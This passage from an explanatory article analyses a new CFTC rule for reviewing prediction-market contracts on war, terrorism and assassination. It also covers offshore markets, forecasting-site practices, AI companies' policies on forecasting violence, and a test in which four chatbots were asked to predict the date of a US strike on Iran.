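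The proposal defines the activities broadly. Unlike the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, the CFTC would set no minimum number of deaths, so a single hostile military act, organised civil unrest or violence by an organised militia would each be enough. A contract on a coup would probably qualify too, at least if the plotters used force.

"Assassination" would cover any intentional killing of an individual outside the United States. The agency would treat anyone who is the subject of a contract as prominent enough for their killing to count. The term doesn't need to cover killings inside the country, because murder is illegal there and illegal activity is already on the list.

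The proposal's definition of terrorism covers only acts outside the United States, but one of its examples is a cyberattack that cuts off New York's electricity. This inconsistency probably makes no practical difference, since such an attack would also be illegal under American law.

Exchanges can't avoid review by using neutral wording. In the proposal, a contract on whether Nicolás Maduro will be "out of office" by a certain date involves assassination, because his killing would settle it. An exchange could avoid this by paying out only if he leaves for a specified reason, such as losing an election, resigning or dying naturally. The same reasoning would apply to the contracts on Ali Khamenei being "out" as Iran's leader.

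Ceasefires are harder to classify. A contract that pays out if two armies stop shooting seems to depend on an event within a war, while one that pays out if two presidents sign a treaty looks more like the airport example, since that is a lawful act of government. An exchange might therefore be able to offer bets on peace agreements but not on whether the fighting has stopped. That would also make some disputes easier to settle, because a signature is easier to verify than a halt in fighting.

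### Why the CFTC expects to reject them

When the CFTC reviews a contract, it will consider whether the contract helps people protect themselves against a loss and whether its price is informative. It will weigh these benefits against the risks that the outcome could be unclear or that someone could manipulate the contract or misuse confidential information, and it will consider whether the exchange can police the trading. EconoTimes reports that the agency expects contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war to fail the review "in the overwhelming majority of cases".

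One reason in the June proposal is that a contract on an attack gives someone a financial motive to carry it out. The agency also says that profiting from a possible assassination is contrary to the public interest. Senators made the same objections to the Pentagon's market in 2003.

Another reason is that people with security clearances could use secret information to bet, as prosecutors say a US soldier did before the raid that captured Maduro. Foreign intelligence services could seek out such people for information worth trading on. People planning an attack could also bet against it to make the target look safe. Like Senator Wyden, the CFTC wants anyone who learns of a plot to tell the authorities instead of trading on it.

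The agency's claim that these contracts have "very little informational value" is weaker. It argues that the public can't see the most important evidence and the people who can see it aren't allowed to trade. That is a good argument about the date of a secret raid, but it doesn't fit Russia's invasion of Ukraine, where the market gave a clear warning. But Metaculus gave one too, so a ban on the contracts wouldn't have left the public uninformed.

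A ban would also cost the exchanges little. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* cites reports that sports make up more than 85% of trading on Kalshi, one of the largest American exchanges. Most of the industry's disputes with regulators are about sports contracts, on which the CFTC is much more permissive.

A ban would most hurt people who would use the contracts as insurance, such as a resident who bets on war so that the winnings would pay for her family's escape. The CFTC will count that use in a contract's favour. But it reviews the contract as a whole rather than each buyer's reasons, and an exchange can't easily offer the contract to her without also offering it to people who want to gamble.

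### A slow review for short contracts

The review follows a fixed timetable:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Within 10 days of listing | The CFTC starts the review |
| Day 15 of the review | The exchange receives the agency's written concerns |
| Day 30 | The exchange may respond and propose changes or safeguards |
| Day 60 | The CFTC's director of market oversight may make a recommendation, if its general counsel agrees |
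| Day 70 | The exchange may respond again |
| Day 90 | The commission may issue an order banning the contract |

The commission can extend the review only if the exchange asks for or agrees to more time. If the commission issues no order by the end of the review, the contract can now stay on the market, whereas the 2011 rule required the commission to approve or reject any contract it had begun to review. A divided, busy or unwilling commission could therefore let a contract on war continue without having to defend it.

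The timetable is also too slow for many bets on military action. An exchange could list a contract on Monday that pays out if one country bombs another by Friday. The CFTC would have ten days just to start its review, and the contract would have settled by then. A longer contract could trade for up to 100 days before the agency banned it.

The agency can ask an exchange to suspend trading during a review, but in June it acknowledged that the law doesn't require the exchange to comply. It accepted that people would therefore trade some contracts it later found contrary to the public interest. If the agency bans a contract that is still open, the exchange has to close out traders' positions.

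This weakness matters less if exchanges expect to lose. Under the June proposal, the CFTC can review similar contracts as a group and ban them all with one order. An exchange that had already lost a case about air strikes would have little reason to spend money designing another such contract. The agency also has other powers, such as halting a contract while it investigates whether the exchange falsely certified that the contract was hard to manipulate.

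The rule takes effect 60 days after its publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The commission approved it on 4 December, so it can't take effect before February 2027. Gayed quotes Selig calling it a "durable, transparent framework", but it's uncertain how long the rule will last. The agency has gone from proposing a blanket ban to adopting individual reviews in under three years, and a later commission could change the rule again.

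### Offshore markets

The 2010 law covers only contracts listed on exchanges registered with the CFTC. The agency notes that the soldier accused over the Maduro raid had traded on an unregistered platform. The CFTC could charge him with misusing confidential information, but the new review gives it no power to remove the contracts he bought. Polymarket's international site listed those contracts, along with many of the other bets on war described in earlier sections.

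Rejecting war contracts on American exchanges could therefore push some betting offshore. Registered exchanges have to watch for manipulation and enforce the terms of their contracts, and the CFTC gives them credit for checking customers' identities and barring likely insiders. Offshore markets may do none of this. Even so, a ban would stop mainstream American brokerages from offering bets on war to millions of customers, most of whom would probably never open an offshore account.

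### Forecasts without a contract

None of these CFTC rules covers a forecast on its own, because the agency's authority is over futures and swaps. Under the definition most relevant to event contracts, a swap is an agreement in which a purchase, sale, payment or delivery depends on whether an event happens. When an AI assistant tells a user that there is a 5% chance of war, no payment depends on whether war happens, even if the user pays for a subscription.

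It would be different if a company took money from users and paid it out according to whether a war started. Calling the product a forecasting game or having an AI agent place the trade wouldn't change what users were buying. CFTC rules already prohibit people from trading on confidential information in breach of a duty, and a soldier who told an agent to trade on a secret would still be the one misusing it.

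Most of the CFTC's reasons for rejecting war contracts don't apply to a forecast that nobody can bet on. The main exception is secrecy, because a forecaster who can't see the best evidence about a planned raid has the same problem with or without a market. That is a reason to give an uncertain forecast, but the agency has never suggested that it is a reason to forbid one.

### What forecasting sites ask

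Forecasting sites that don't take bets, such as Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, have asked about wars and coups, naming the countries and governments involved. The answers were useful to the public.

Metaculus has been more cautious about questions on individuals. It has long told people in its guidelines not to write questions about when a particular person will die. If the public has a real interest in a politician's future, it suggests asking when that person will leave office. It also discourages questions that would give someone a reason to change the answer by doing something illegal or harmful.

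Metaculus recommends the wording "out of office" to avoid inviting thousands of people to discuss someone's death. The CFTC gives almost the opposite advice, objecting to the same words because they would let a killer collect a payout. Both positions make sense, since Metaculus forecasters have no contract that pays them if the politician dies. But with the neutral wording, readers can't tell whether a 20% chance that a president will leave office means he might resign or is in serious danger.

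Some markets have accepted stricter limits in return for permission to operate. PredictIt, a small American market run for educational purposes, opened under a 2014 letter in which CFTC staff said they wouldn't recommend action against it if it met certain conditions. It has survived under those conditions, which, according to the CFTC, limit how much each trader can risk and allow questions about elections and other political events "not involving war, terrorism, or assassination".

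Larger markets have sometimes disallowed a contract only after a public outcry, as Polymarket did with its contract on the airmen shot down in Iran. Kalshi's refunds after Khamenei's death also came late. Refunds remove some of the profit from a killing, but they don't stop the market from drawing attention to the person beforehand.

### What AI companies say

The leading AI companies' published policies mostly concern helping people commit violence, not estimating how likely it is. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit using its products for terrorism or violence, and separately for real-money gambling, but contain no specific rule about forecasting wars. They clearly allow a resident to ask about the risk to her city. Asking the same question in order to gamble might violate them, but the assistant often cannot tell that the question is about a bet.

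Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should be calibrated and admit when it doesn't know something. That favours giving a resident an honest probability over claiming to know that war is coming, and it counts against a vague refusal when there is enough evidence for a rough estimate. But the constitution doesn't specifically cover requests for the odds of a coup or an assassination, so Claude has to work out how to answer them from general principles.

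Letting AI assistants use judgement is sensible, because under a rule against all questions about violence they would have to refuse aid workers as well as gamblers. But it also makes their behaviour hard to predict, since users can't look up whether an assistant will give a probability, and two assistants trained on similar principles may answer differently.

Some AI companies have announced plans to add prediction market data to their products. In June 2025 X, the social network owned by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, named Polymarket its official prediction market partner and planned to combine Polymarket's data with Grok, xAI's assistant. In November 2025 Google said it would add prices from Kalshi and Polymarket to Google Finance, so people could see them when they asked about future events.

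These partnerships can give users more up-to-date forecasts, but they also make it easier to mistake a betting price for an AI company's own estimate. If the new CFTC rule leads registered exchanges to stop listing contracts on war, the only prices an assistant can quote may come from offshore markets, which have less protection against insider trading and manipulation. A company that doesn't want to be associated with betting on war would then have to leave those prices out or tell users where they came from.

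### Four chatbots and one date

In February 2026 The Jerusalem Post asked four chatbots when the United States would strike Iran. Their responses ranged from a refusal to predictions of exact dates. The strikes began on 28 February, the date one of the chatbots had named.

The correct answer is less impressive than it sounds. Anyone following the news that month could see that an attack was likely soon, which left only a few plausible weeks. Polymarket traders gave 28 February a 17% chance. If that price was fair, a chatbot that picked the date without any special insight had about a one in six chance of being right.

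The newspaper also had several forecasts to choose from, which made it more likely that one would be right by luck. Suppose three chatbots name three different dates, and the public evidence gives those dates chances of 17%, 12% and 8%. Only one date can be right, so we can add the chances. There is a 37% chance that one of the chatbots will name the right date and seem unusually skilled, even if none of them forecasts better than an ordinary newspaper reader.

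Repeated success by one chatbot picked in advance would be more impressive. If each date had a 17% chance, a chatbot with no special skill would get three out of three right only about 0.5% of the time. One success is much weaker evidence of skill, especially when people decide which chatbot to praise after they know the answer.

Asking for a date also hides how likely the chatbot rates that date. A chatbot that answers "28 February" might give that date a 90% chance, or a 17% chance that is only slightly higher than any other date's. The second could be an excellent forecast, but a reader who sees only the date will take it for a confident prediction. A family given that date might stay in a dangerous city until the 27th, even though the chatbot had rated an earlier attack as quite possible.

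The test is better evidence of how inconsistent AI assistants are. People who asked the same question on the same day could get a refusal from one company's product and a precise date from another's. Neither response included the information they most needed, how likely an attack was and how soon it might come.
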